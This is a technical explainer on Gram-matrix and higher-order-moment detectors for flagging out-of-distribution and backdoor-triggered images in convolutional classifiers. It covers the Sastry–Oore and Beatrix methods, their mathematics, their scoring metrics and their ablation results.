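# Gram-matrix and higher-order-moment detectors for out-of-distribution and backdoored inputs

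## What is being detected, and how detectors are scored

Gram-matrix detectors are statistical tests that run alongside a trained neural network to flag abnormal inputs. They measure how strongly the network's channels activate together and compare the result with what normal inputs produce. The "higher-order" part repeats this measurement on powers of the activations, which gives the largest activations more weight. The two main methods have different targets. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) introduced a detector for images that belong to none of the classes in the network's training data. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Beatrix, which detects images that trigger a hidden behaviour an attacker has planted in the network.

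### Channels and feature maps

The usual image classifier is a convolutional network, which is a stack of layers that each contain small learned filters. A filter slides over the image, or over the output of the layer below, and computes one number, called an activation, at each position. Each filter is a channel of its layer, and its grid of activations is its feature map.

A Gram matrix measures how much each pair of channels in a layer activates in the same places. Each entry is the sum of the position-by-position products of two channels' feature maps. For example, a layer might have two 2 × 2 filters. One subtracts the two left-hand pixels under it from the two right-hand ones, so it responds to vertical edges. The other subtracts the upper two pixels from the lower two, so it responds to horizontal edges. Each filter fits into a 4 × 4 image at nine positions. If the left half of the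 image is dark (0) and the right half is bright (1), the vertical-edge channel gives 2 at the three positions down the middle and 0 elsewhere. The horizontal-edge channel gives 0 everywhere, so the Gram matrix entry for the two channels is 0. If only the lower right quarter is bright, both channels give 1 at the middle position, over the corner of the bright square. At every other position at least one of them gives 0, so the entry is 1.

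After the last layer, a function called softmax turns the network's class scores into probabilities that sum to one. The class with the largest probability is the network's prediction, and that probability is called its confidence.

### Inputs that belong to no class

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the classes in the training data. For a classifier of animals, pictures of cars are OOD, but a blurred picture of a dog is not, because the right label is still available. A detector that flags the blurred dog raises a false alarm. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors. They call a distribution OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region holds more than that share of its probability mass but arbitrarily little of the normal data's.

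Benchmarks divide OOD inputs into near and far, but they define the two differently. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck), Zhang and colleagues' benchmark counts CIFAR-100 (photographs of other objects) and the similar Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD. It counts house numbers, handwritten digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD, since they differ from the training images in low-level statistics as well as in meaning. Few datasets are clearly far from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so there the benchmark sorts datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, and "near" means hard to detect. *MultiOOD* (2024) treats held-out classes of the same dataset as near and a different dataset as far. According to *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024), the field has no clear consensus on which shifts make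 an input OOD at all. A near-OOD result therefore means little without the names of both datasets. The distinction matters a lot for Gram-matrix detectors, because Sastry and Oore report strong results on far-OOD inputs but concede that their method does not perform well when CIFAR-10 is the training set and CIFAR-100 is the OOD set.

Classifiers can be highly confident on OOD inputs, which limits the obvious test of flagging inputs with low confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns a small lead in the scores into a large lead in probability. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions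 far away from the training data*, measured a CIFAR-10 network whose mean confidence was 0.949 on its own test images, 0.764 on CIFAR-100 and 0.800 on house numbers. The network was more confident on house numbers than on CIFAR-100, although house numbers differ more from its training data. They also proved that, for networks built from piecewise linear units, a common type, multiplying almost any input by a large enough constant pushes the confidence towards 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to real images, because pixel values have an upper limit, but it suggests that the architecture causes the overconfidence and that rescaling the output will not fix it.

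### Inputs that carry a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a network, and the trigger is the input pattern that sets it off. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example, a street-sign classifier that works properly until a particular sticker appears on a stop sign, which it then labels as a speed limit. The attacker plants the backdoor by adding the trigger to some training images and changing their labels. Measuring accuracy on held-out images, the owner's usual check, does not reveal the backdoor because those images lack the sticker. In the street-sign experiments, accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

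Confidence is even less useful for detecting backdoored inputs than for detecting OOD inputs. The attacker has trained the network to give the target label when the trigger is present, and Ma and colleagues point out that the score for that label then far exceeds the others. A rule that flags low-confidence predictions would therefore miss such an input.

Triggers differ in how they depend on the image that carries them:

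- A universal trigger is one pattern that works on every input. Its generality is also its weakness, since a defender can cut a suspicious patch out of one image, paste it on others and see whether they all change class, as *Demon in the Variant* (2019) explains.
- A source-specific trigger is also a single pattern, but it works only on images of one class. On everything else the sticker does nothing, and the cut-and-paste test mostly comes up empty.
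- A sample-specific trigger (many papers say "dynamic") is different for each image. A second network generates it, and a trigger made for one image should fail on another. When Ma and colleagues reproduced such an attack on CIFAR-10, 99.4% of images with their own trigger went to the attacker's class, while the network still classified 88.6% of images correctly when they carried a trigger made for a different image.

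Backdoor triggers vary in appearance. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists visible patches, faint blended patterns, natural attributes such as a pair of glasses, and slight geometric warps.

A triggered image is not out-of-distribution by the definition above, because a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign, and images like it were in the poisoned training set. Ma and colleagues nevertheless treat the two detection problems as closely related. They expect the network's internal representations to retain some of the difference between the triggered images it assigns to a class and the clean images of that class, which look nothing alike.

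### The shared idea

Both detectors treat an input as suspect when the activations behind its prediction are unlike those of normal inputs with the same predicted label. In Sastry and Oore's example, if the network predicts "dog" but its intermediate activity is atypical of the dogs in the training set, something is wrong with the input. The detectors have to compare activations class by class, because activity that is ordinary for a truck may be very odd for a dog.

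Detecting inputs unlike normal ones requires a measure of difference, which statistical moments can provide. A channel's mean is its average activation over many normal inputs. The covariance of two channels measures how much they rise and fall together around their means, and a channel's covariance with itself is its variance. Higher moments average third, fourth or higher powers, so rare large activations affect them more.

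Suppose normal inputs give some channel an activation of 1 or 3, equally often. A second group gives it an activation of 2 with probability 3/4, and 0 or 4 with probability 1/8 each. Both groups have mean 2 and variance 1, so no test on the mean and variance can separate them. But the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is 1 in the first group and 4 in the second. Higher moments can therefore in principle expose a difference that lower ones miss, though they are harder to estimate because a single extreme value can dominate an average of fourth powers.

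Ma and colleagues argue that detecting sample-specific triggers requires more than comparing means. They say that earlier backdoor detectors mostly compare the mean features of clean and triggered inputs, and that sample-specific triggers make these means less distinct. The average product of two activations can change even when their means do not, because it equals the product of the means plus the covariance. Gram entries therefore contain information that the means lack, but this does not show whether real abnormal inputs differ from normal ones in ways that only high powers detect.

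### Three jobs under one name

Backdoor papers use "detection" for several jobs, and a good result on one of them says little about the others.

Both Gram detectors judge each image individually at run time, before anyone acts on the prediction. They need access to the network's internal activations and normal inputs from each class, though in very different amounts. Sastry and Oore take the normal range of each Gram entry from the whole training set and use a tenth of the held-out images to put the layers on a common scale. Ma and colleagues assume that a defender with a suspect model has little trusted data, and use 30 clean images per class. Neither method needs examples of abnormal inputs, unlike several older OOD detectors, including the form of the Mahalanobis detector (based on distance from a class mean, relative to the covariance) that Sastry and Oore compare against. Zhang and colleagues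 warn that tuning detectors on the OOD test data gives overoptimistic results.

Someone who holds the training set can search it for poisoned examples, remove them and retrain. The search can examine all the examples in a class together, both clean and poisoned. Spectral signatures, for instance, look for the trace that poisoned examples leave in the main direction of variation of their class. Someone who has downloaded a finished model usually cannot use these methods because they do not have the training set.

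Finding the infected class of a model means identifying the label to which the backdoor leads. Beatrix does this in a second stage, which collects the inputs that the model has assigned to a class, splits them by their run-time verdicts, and tests whether the two groups come from the same distribution. This requires a record of past inputs that includes some triggered ones. SCAn, the detector from *Demon in the Variant*, needs about 50 triggered images to become reliable, and Ma and colleagues object that by then an attacker may have passed a login system dozens of times. Neural Cleanse, an older method, needs no triggered inputs. It assumes that the trigger is universal and searches for a small pattern that would make the model assign every clean image to a given class.

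Scores for different detection tasks are easy to confuse. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) lists Beatrix among inference-time defences, but the 91.1% F1 score in the Beatrix paper's abstract is for finding infected classes. On the same traffic-sign data and against the same kind of attack, Beatrix's F1 score for flagging single inputs is 99.8%.

### The scores

A detector gives each input a number, here called the deviation score, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random abnormal input has a higher deviation score than a random normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

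The detection rate at 5% false alarms is the share of abnormal inputs that score above a threshold exceeded by 5% of normal inputs. This rate can be low even when the AUROC is fairly high. In the experiment by Hein and colleagues, confidence separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.85, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images detected only about 22% of the house numbers.

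OOD and backdoor papers report this detection rate under different names, depending on which inputs they call "positive". Sastry and Oore call normal inputs positive, so the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of normal inputs that the detector accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of abnormal inputs that it flags. Ma and colleagues call triggered inputs positive, so the TPR is the share of abnormal inputs flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs flagged. A 95% TPR in the first convention therefore corresponds to the same threshold as a 5% FPR in the second. Swapping the positive class does not change AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, but it does change other figures. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) took normal inputs as positive and version 1.5 takes OOD inputs, so "FPR at 95% TPR" means something different in each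 version.

| Source | "Positive" | Figure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and Oore | normal | TNR at 95% TPR | abnormal inputs caught, at 5% false alarms |
| Ma and colleagues | triggered | TPR at 5% FPR | abnormal inputs caught, at 5% false alarms |
| *OpenOOD* | normal | FPR at 95% TPR | abnormal inputs missed, at 5% false alarms |
| Zhang and colleagues | OOD | FPR at 95% TPR | false alarms, when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs |

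Backdoor papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of abnormal cases caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 43 infected models with 43 classes each, giving 43 infected classes and 1,806 clean ones. It flagged 86 classes, 8 of them correctly, so recall is 8/43 (18.6%), precision is 8/86 (9.3%), and F1 is 12.4%. Precision is low partly because clean classes outnumber infected ones 42 to 1, so a false-alarm rate of only 4.3% still produces 78 false alarms.

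Precision and F1 depend on how common abnormal cases are in the test set, but AUROC and the detection rate do not. For single inputs, Ma and colleagues tested on sets of 4,000 images, half of them with triggers. On such a set, a detector that catches 95% of abnormal inputs with a 5% false alarm rate raises 1,900 true alarms and 100 false ones, so its F1 is 95%. On 10,000 normal inputs and 10 abnormal ones, probably closer to what a deployed system receives, the same detector raises about 500 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are then correct, and its F1 is below 4%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

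## Computing Gram matrices and their higher orders from activations

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), used Gram matrices of a network's feature maps to describe a picture's style, meaning its textures and patterns rather than the objects it shows. Sastry and Oore adopted the same matrix for OOD detection and added versions built from powers of the activations. Ma and colleagues then used both for backdoor detection.

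### The basic matrix

Suppose a layer has n channels and each feature map has m positions (its height times its width). Writing each map as a row of m numbers and stacking the rows gives an n × m matrix F. The layer's Gram matrix for this input is

G = F Fᵀ, with entries Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

where Fᵀ is F with its rows and columns exchanged, and the sum runs over the positions k = 1 to m. The entry for channels i and j equals the entry for j and i, so only n(n+1)/2 entries are distinct. Of these, n lie on the diagonal, and each is the sum of squares of one channel's activations. The rest compare two different channels. A layer with 64 channels has 2,080 distinct entries, and one with 512 channels has 131,328.

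Summing over positions discards location, so applying the same permutation to the positions in every map of a layer leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. This makes the Gram matrix suitable for describing texture, because a patch of brickwork gives much the same products wherever it appears in the image. It also means that the matrix captures the layout of a scene only to the extent that individual activations already encode it.

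Both papers call the entries feature correlations, which is a loose use of the word. A correlation subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its spread, and a Gram entry does neither. For a single image, dividing an entry by m gives

Gᵢⱼ / m = (mean of i) × (mean of j) + (covariance of i and j)

with means and covariance taken over the positions in that image. A channel that is 3 at all four positions of a small map and another that is 2 at all four have an entry of 24, although neither varies at all and their covariance is zero. So an entry can be abnormally large because one channel is too active overall, or because two channels peak in the same places more than they usually do. The number alone does not reveal which.

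### Powers and roots

The order-p Gram matrix raises every activation to the power p before multiplying, then takes the p-th root of every entry:

Gᵖ = (Fᵖ (Fᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p), with entries Gᵖᵢⱼ = (Σₖ Fᵢₖᵖ Fⱼₖᵖ)^(1/p)

The powers and roots apply to individual numbers, so these are not matrix powers in the usual sense. Order 1 is the basic matrix.

Sastry and Oore introduced the powers after examining OOD images that an order-1 detector missed. These images produced many tiny activations, whose products added up to normal-looking entries. For example, if two channels both reach 2 at one position on normal images and are 0 elsewhere, their entry is 4. An abnormal image that gives both channels 0.2 at a hundred positions also has an entry of 100 × 0.04 = 4. At order 2, the normal entry is still 4, but the abnormal one is √(100 × 0.0016) = 0.4. Raising activations to a power shrinks small ones relative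 to large ones, which keeps many small products from adding up to one large product.

The root keeps entries of all orders on the same scale. An activation of 3 contributes 9 to its channel's diagonal entry at order 1. At order 10 it contributes 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion, which the root brings back to 9. With the root, doubling every activation in the layer multiplies every entry by four at every order.

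For non-negative activations, the root changes how far inputs fall outside a normal range but not which inputs do. A number lies between two limits exactly when its p-th root lies between the roots of those limits. But a rooted order-10 entry 10% above its upper limit would be 159% above it without the root. Both detectors score an entry by its excess relative to the limit, so without the root the high orders would outweigh the low ones in the total.

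Sastry and Oore use orders 1 to 10 because higher exponents need extra computation to avoid overflow. The largest activation they saw in the convolution layers of a CIFAR-10 network was 6.5. At order 10 this becomes 6.5²⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, which is below the limit of 32-bit floating-point numbers (about 3 × 10³⁸). In 16-bit arithmetic, which many deployed networks use to save time, the limit is 65,504, and 6.5⁶ already exceeds it, so order 3 would overflow. The scaling rule makes it possible to avoid this by dividing the layer's activations by their largest value, computing the entries, and multiplying them by the square of that value.

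### Two maps that order 1 cannot separate

A single channel over four positions is enough to show what a higher order can add. Suppose one input gives the map (0, 0, 2, 2) and another gives (2.732, 0.423, 0.423, 0.423). Both maps have mean 1 and both have squares that sum to 8, so their spread over the positions is the same too. The channel's diagonal entry at several orders is:

| Order | (0, 0, 2, 2) | (2.732, 0.423, 0.423, 0.423) |
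|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 7.47 |
| 4 | 4.76 | 7.46 |
| 10 | 4.29 | 7.46 |
| limit for large p | 4.00 | 7.46 |

At order 2, the first map gives the square root of 0 + 0 + 16 + 16, or about 5.7. The second gives the square root of 55.7 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.03, or about 7.5, and nearly all of that sum comes from one position. So order 2 can distinguish a map with one sharp peak from a map with two lower ones, which order 1 cannot do here.

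The example uses two maps built to agree at order 1. Real abnormal inputs may already differ at order 1, or may differ in ways that don't show up at any order, so experiments are needed to tell whether the extra orders help. Sastry and Oore found that they helped for most of their dataset pairs, but not when CIFAR-10 was the training set and CIFAR-100 the OOD set.

### What the entries measure at any order

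The results here and in the next two subsections are derivations from the formula, not experimental findings.

Before the root, an order-p entry is a sum of terms Fᵢₖᵖ Fⱼₖᵖ, so it is a moment of a pair of channels with total degree 2p. Raising p raises the degree, but no order measures three or more channels jointly. The entries also miss some moments of the pair because both channels always have the same exponent. For channels a and b, order 2 contains a²b² but not a³b.

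Two inputs can have identical Gram matrices at every order even if they differ in whether three channels are active at the same position. Suppose all activations are 0 or 1, and on both inputs the first channel has the map (0, 0, 1, 1) and the second has (0, 1, 0, 1). The third channel has the map (0, 1, 1, 0) on the first input and (1, 0, 0, 1) on the second. On both inputs, every channel is active at two positions and every pair of channels is active together at exactly one. Powers leave 0 and 1 unchanged, so the Gram matrices are identical at every order. Yet all three channels are active together at the last position on the second input and nowhere on the first. A detector could still pick up this difference at the next layer if some filter there responds to the three channels in combination.

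As p grows, an entry approaches the largest product that the two activations reach at any single position. Suppose the activations are non-negative and call that largest product M. The sum before the root is at least Mᵖ, because one position contributes that much, and at most m × Mᵖ, because no position contributes more. Taking the root gives

M ≤ Gᵖᵢⱼ ≤ m^(1/p) × M

and m^(1/p) tends to 1. On the diagonal, M is the square of the channel's highest activation, which is why the columns in the table end at 2² = 4 and 2.732² = 7.46. For two channels, M is the largest product at a shared position, not the product of their separate peaks. If one channel has the map (5, 0) and the other (0, 5), their entry is 0 at every order.

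How close order 10 comes to this limit depends on the size of the map. The order-10 entry can be up to twice the largest product on a map with 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, but at most 1.32 times the largest product on a 4 × 4 map. The same reasoning bounds the ratio between neighbouring orders. On 1,024 positions, the order-1 entry can be up to 32 times the order-2 entry, but the order-9 entry exceeds the order-10 entry by at most 8%. The last few orders are therefore nearly the same. This fits Sastry and Oore's observation that detection by single orders eventually levels off as the order rises.

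Some activations can be negative because Sastry and Oore count the direct output of any convolution or activation function as a layer, and convolution outputs can have either sign. Odd powers preserve an activation's sign, while even powers remove it. If one channel has the map (3, −3) and another has (3, 3), the products cancel and the entry is 0 at every odd order, but it is 12.7 at order 2. Even orders can therefore register strong joint activity that cancels out at odd orders.

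### Row sums

Storing every entry takes a lot of memory. The code that Sastry and Oore released for a network trained on house numbers records six sets of activations in each of the network's 16 blocks, with between 64 and 512 channels per set. This gives about 3.8 million distinct entries per order and 38 million over ten orders. The detector also needs a minimum and a maximum of each entry for each of the ten classes, which brings the total to more than 750 million stored numbers.

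The more compact version adds up each row of the Gram matrix and keeps only the n sums. For the same network this leaves about 227,000 values per image, roughly 170 times fewer. Sastry and Oore used row sums for their published results and report that the substitution changed their results by less than 0.5%, usually imperceptibly. A row sum measures how strongly one channel activates together with all the channels of its layer, itself included. It can miss an anomaly that leaves the total unchanged, for example when one entry in the row rises by as much as another falls.

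The paper and the code take the root and sum the rows in different orders. The paper describes row sums of the order-p Gram matrix, which already includes the root. The code by Sastry and Oore sums each row first, then takes the root of the total, keeping its sign. If a row contains 9 and 16 at order 2 before the root, the paper's version gives 3 + 4 = 7 and the code's gives √25 = 5. The two agree at order 1.

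Summing each row before taking the root has two consequences. First, a program can compute the sums without forming the n × n matrix, although the released code does form it. The sum of row i is Σₖ Fᵢₖᵖ (Σⱼ Fⱼₖᵖ), so the program can add up the powers of all channels at each position once, then multiply each channel's powers by these totals and sum over positions. This does not work if the root comes first, because the root of a sum is not the sum of the roots.

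Higher orders also recover some of the information lost by summing each row. Suppose a row has entries 5 and 5 on normal inputs and 9 and 1 on an abnormal one, with each entry coming from a single position. At order 1, both rows sum to 10. At order 2, the code's version gives √50 ≈ 7.1 for the normal input and √82 ≈ 9.1 for the abnormal one. With the full set of entries, order 1 would have been enough to tell them apart. Since Sastry and Oore tested single orders on row sums, part of the gain they measured from higher orders may come from recovering this lost information rather than from new information about the activations.

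Other implementations inherit the code's version. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gram*, part of a library of OOD detectors, also sums before taking the root, and by default it uses as many orders as the user has chosen layers. Unlike the original, it adds all the row sums in a layer into one number and compares this with the smallest and largest row sums for any single channel in training. A sum over all channels will often exceed the largest value for one channel even on normal inputs, so the comparison no longer tests whether each channel is within its own range. A benchmark score for "Gram" may therefore come from a rather different detector than the paper's.

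### Layers with a single position

Some layers have only one number per channel. In a fully connected layer every unit takes input from the whole layer below, so there is no grid of positions. Global average pooling, a common step before the final layer, replaces each feature map by its mean. In both cases m = 1, and the sum in the Gram formula has a single term. For non-negative activations a and b, the entry is

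(aᵖ bᵖ)^(1/p) = a × b

at every order. If the activations can be negative, odd orders give ab and even orders give its absolute value, which order 1 already determines. Higher orders of single entries therefore add no information in such a layer. Computing ten of them counts the same deviation ten times.

Order 1 can still be useful there. Two channels may each range from 0 to 10 on normal inputs but never be high together, so their product stays below 20. An input that produces 8 in both channels is within each channel's normal range, but the product is 64, which is above the normal limit of 20.

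Row sums behave differently because they depend on whether the root is taken before or after summing. Suppose a layer has two units with activations 3 and 4. If the root comes first, the row sums are 3 × 7 = 21 and 4 × 7 = 28 at every order. If the sum comes first, as in the code by Sastry and Oore, they are 21 and 28 at order 1 but 3 × 5 = 15 and 4 × 5 = 20 at order 2. In general, the sum-first version gives unit i a row sum equal to its activation times the p-norm of the layer, (Σⱼ Fⱼᵖ)^(1/p). This norm is the sum of all activations at p = 1 and approaches the largest activation as p grows. Higher orders therefore change the statistic in this version, by measuring how far a few units dominate the layer.

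Sastry and Oore also applied their method to fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. With one hidden layer of 300 units, it detected 98.6% of images of Japanese characters at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 47.7% for the network's confidence. Higher orders of individual entries cannot have contributed to that result. The p-norms may have, if the experiment used the released row-sum formula, but the paper does not report results for each order separately for these networks.

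### The moment argument for Beatrix

Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason why Gram matrices should expose triggers that earlier backdoor detectors miss. They represent an input by a vector x of activations and raise each component to the power p. For inputs from any distribution, the average of the resulting Gram matrix is

E[xᵖ (xᵖ)ᵀ] = u uᵀ + S

where E denotes an average over inputs, u is the mean vector of xᵖ and S is its covariance matrix. They write the same equation for triggered inputs, with their own mean and covariance, and subtract. The difference contains a part that comes from the means and a part that comes from the covariances. Detectors that compare only means miss the covariance part. According to the paper, repeating the comparison at several values of p captures more.

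The algebra is correct, but it concerns averages over many inputs, and a difference in averages is not enough for Beatrix, which has to classify one input at a time. Suppose clean inputs give two pooled channels the activations (1, 1) or (3, 3), equally often, and triggered inputs give them (1, 3) or (3, 1), equally often. Each channel has mean 2 in both groups. The average product is 5 on clean inputs and 3 on triggered ones, so the expected Gram matrices differ. But each clean input has a product of 1 or 9, and any interval that contains both values also contains 3, the product for every triggered input. Each diagonal entry is 1 or 9 in both groups, so a detector that checks whether each entry is in its normal range flags none of the triggered inputs.

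The detector can also flag inputs from a group whose average entries match those of normal inputs. In the earlier example of two groups with equal mean and variance, a channel is 1 or 3 on normal inputs, and on the second group it is mostly 2 but sometimes 0 or 4. The average square is 5 in both groups, so their expected order-1 entries are equal. The squares on normal inputs are 1 and 9. If the detector uses these as its limits, it flags every member of the second group whose square is 0 or 16, which is a quarter of the group. It does so at order 1, even though the groups differ only in their higher moments, because a range test responds to extreme individual values.

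The argument also differs from the detector because it treats x as a vector and takes no root. Different values of p therefore give different moments over the population. Ma and colleagues' definition of the detector uses a matrix with m positions per channel and takes the p-th root of each entry. Applying that definition to the vector in the argument would give the same entry at every order for non-negative activations, as shown above, so the proposed benefit of using several orders would disappear.

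A version of the argument holds for a single input if the averages are taken over positions within the image. An order-p entry before the root, divided by m, is then a moment of the activations in that image, and it splits into a product of means plus a covariance in the same way. A triggered image would differ from a clean one in having an unusual distribution of activations across its positions. A trigger could plausibly cause this, but the equation does not prove that it does. The estimate also uses few samples in the deeper layers, where a map may have only 16 positions and neighbouring positions depend on much of the same part of the image.

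It therefore matters whether an implementation of Beatrix pools the features before computing the Gram matrix. The definition by Ma and colleagues does not, since it sets m to the height times the width of the feature map. Their experiments are consistent with this, because the false alarm rate changed with the number of orders before settling at about four, which could not happen with single Gram entries computed from a non-negative pooled vector. Reimplementations can differ, and BackdoorBench's *detection_pretrain.beatrix* documents one in which the user chooses the layer. Anyone running such a version should check the shape of the features that reach the Gram step. If there is one number per channel and the code does not sum rows before taking the root, order 1 gives the same result on non-negative activations as any larger set of orders, with less computation.

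## Scoring an input for out-of-distribution detection

One image produces thousands or millions of Gram entries, and an OOD detector has to reduce them to a single deviation score. Sastry and Oore compare each entry with the smallest and largest values it took on training images of the same predicted class. They then add up how far the entries fall outside those ranges to get the score.

### The procedure

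1. Run the training images through the network and group them by predicted class. For each class, layer, order (1 to 10) and Gram entry, record the minimum and the maximum.
2. For a new image, find the predicted class and compare each entry with that class's range. An entry inside the range has deviation 0. An entry below it has deviation (min − value) / |min|, and an entry above it has deviation (value − max) / |max|.
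3. Within each layer, add the deviations of all entries at all orders.
4. Divide each layer's sum by the mean of that sum on held-out normal images.
5. Add the results over all layers. This total is the deviation score.
6. Flag the image if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores of normal images.

Suppose an entry ranges from 2 to 10 on the training images that the network labels "dog". On a new image labelled "dog", the entry is 13, so its deviation is (13 − 10) / 10 = 0.3. If every other entry in the layer is within its range, the layer's deviation is 0.3. Suppose a second layer has a deviation of 6. Held-out normal images have mean deviations of 0.1 in the first layer and 4 in the second, so the score is 0.3/0.1 + 6/4 = 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. Without dividing by these means, the total would be 6.3, nearly all of it from the second layer, even though the first layer's deviation is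 more unusual.

The division also makes each layer's term average 1 on the held-out images, so the average score on those images equals the number of layers, which is 2 here. If the threshold is set so that 95% of normal images score below it, and that threshold is, for example, 4, the detector flags an image that scores 4.5.

The layer means have to come from images outside the training set, because every training image lies inside the ranges it helped to set and so has zero deviation in every layer. Sastry and Oore average their results over ten random choices of these outside images. They use the same layer means for all classes.

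In their experiments the threshold comes from the test images themselves, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5%. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but anyone deploying a detector has to estimate the threshold from a sample. With 1,000 held-out images, the standard error of the false alarm rate is about 0.7 percentage points, so a threshold meant to give 5% could easily give 4% or 6%.

Grouping training images by predicted class matches the conditions at run time, when the true label isn't available. If the network mistakes a training picture of a truck for a car, that picture counts towards the range for cars. The version in pytorch-ood groups training images by their true labels instead. The difference is small for a network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly, and larger for a less accurate one.

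The published version of *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2020) adds an optional step that divides the score by the network's confidence. A score of 4.5 becomes 5 at a confidence of 0.9 and 9 at a confidence of 0.5. Sastry and Oore report that this improves detection marginally in some cases. It cannot help with an image whose deviation is zero, because the score stays at zero at any confidence. Their released code for a network trained on house numbers always divides by the confidence, and its output matches the paper's main results, so those results probably include this step. A reimplementation without it may give slightly different figures.

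### Ranges compared with means and variances

When activations cannot be negative, the score responds more to unusually active channels than to unusually quiet ones. Gram entries cannot be negative either, so an entry's deviation below the range is at most 1, while its deviation above the range has no limit. For example, with a range of 2 to 10, a value of 0 gives a deviation of (2 − 0) / 2 = 1, and a value of 50 gives (50 − 10) / 10 = 4.

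Normal images rarely fall outside the range of any particular entry. If a new normal image resembles the n training images of its class, each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to have the largest value of an entry, and equally likely to have the smallest. The chance that the new image falls outside the range is therefore 2/(n + 1), or 0.04% for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. With 227,000 row sums per image, as in the network in the previous section, a normal image would still have about 90 row sums outside their ranges on average. The real number is probably higher, because the network was trained on the other n images but not on the new one.

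Sastry and Oore compared the range test with a more conventional measure. It records the mean and variance of each entry and gives a new value the deviation

(value − mean)² / variance

Adding this up over all entries assumes that the entries are independent and normally distributed. Sastry and Oore found that the entries are not strictly normally distributed, so this measure also gives some ordinary images a low probability. The range test makes a weaker assumption, since it treats all values between the minimum and maximum as equally acceptable.

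The two measures also differ in how much ordinary variation they add to the score. The squared deviation averages 1 per entry over the training images, so a layer with 512 row sums at each of ten orders totals about 5,120 on an ordinary image. If ten row sums in an abnormal image are each five standard deviations from their means, they raise the total by about 240, or less than 5%, which ordinary differences between images can easily hide. Under the range test, only about two of the 5,120 values fall outside their ranges on an ordinary image, so ten more would stand out.

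The opposite happens when an abnormal image shifts many entries slightly. If all of them stay within their ranges, the range test gives a score of zero. The sum of squared deviations would increase, and it would double if every entry shifted by one standard deviation.

Sastry and Oore ran an ablation, changing or removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. They tested all 12 combinations of three choices of entries, two measures of deviation, and layer sums with or without the division in step 4. They used two common convolutional architectures, ResNet and DenseNet, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. The table shows the mean detection rate at 5% false alarms over 24 combinations of network and OOD dataset. It leaves out the four that set CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

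| Entries | Min/max, layers normalised | Mean/variance, layers normalised | Min/max, plain sum | Mean/variance, plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal only | 95.4 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 77.3 |
| Off-diagonal only | 95.6 | 90.1 | 90.4 | 83.7 |
| All | 95.7 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 83.3 |

The range test did better on average than mean and variance in every row, with or without normalisation. With all entries and normalised layers, its results also varied less across the 24 combinations, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points compared with 14.9 for mean and variance. The largest gap was for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with house numbers as the OOD set, where the range test detected 81.4% and mean and variance detected 33.9%.

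When the networks were trained on house numbers and CIFAR-10 was the OOD set, the mean-and-variance test detected 94.9% of OOD inputs for the ResNet and 94.2% for the DenseNet, compared with 85.5% and 80.2% for the range test. Photographs of objects may shift many Gram-matrix entries in these networks without pushing them out of range, but the ablation does not test this. The range test is the better default when there are no OOD examples for comparing the two, although it does worse on some pairs of datasets.

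### Diagonal and cross-channel entries

In the ablation, the range test gained little from products of different channels. Diagonal entries, which measure each channel separately, reached 95.4%, and adding the cross-channel entries raised this to 95.7%. About three quarters of the gain came from the two networks trained on house numbers with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, where detection rose from 82.6% to 85.5% and from 76.6% to 80.2%. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, adding the cross-channel entries lowered detection of house numbers from 83.1% to 81.4%.

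The off-diagonal (cross-channel) entries helped more under mean and variance. The average rose from 86.6% with the diagonal alone to 90.1% with the off-diagonal entries alone. Sastry and Oore report that the off-diagonal entries did significantly better than the diagonal in 19 of 28 tests. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, for example, detection of Tiny ImageNet inputs rose from 68.0% to 84.2%.

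These comparisons do not isolate the information in cross-channel products, because the ablation used row sums for both the off-diagonal entries and the full matrix. For a layer with 64 channels, it compared 64 individual diagonal entries with 64 sums of many entries each. Such sums are often closer to a normal distribution than the individual entries, and the mean-and-variance method works best on normal distributions, so some of its gain may come from the summing. Row sums could also remove cross-channel information useful to the range test, but this loss was probably small, because using individual entries instead barely changed the results.

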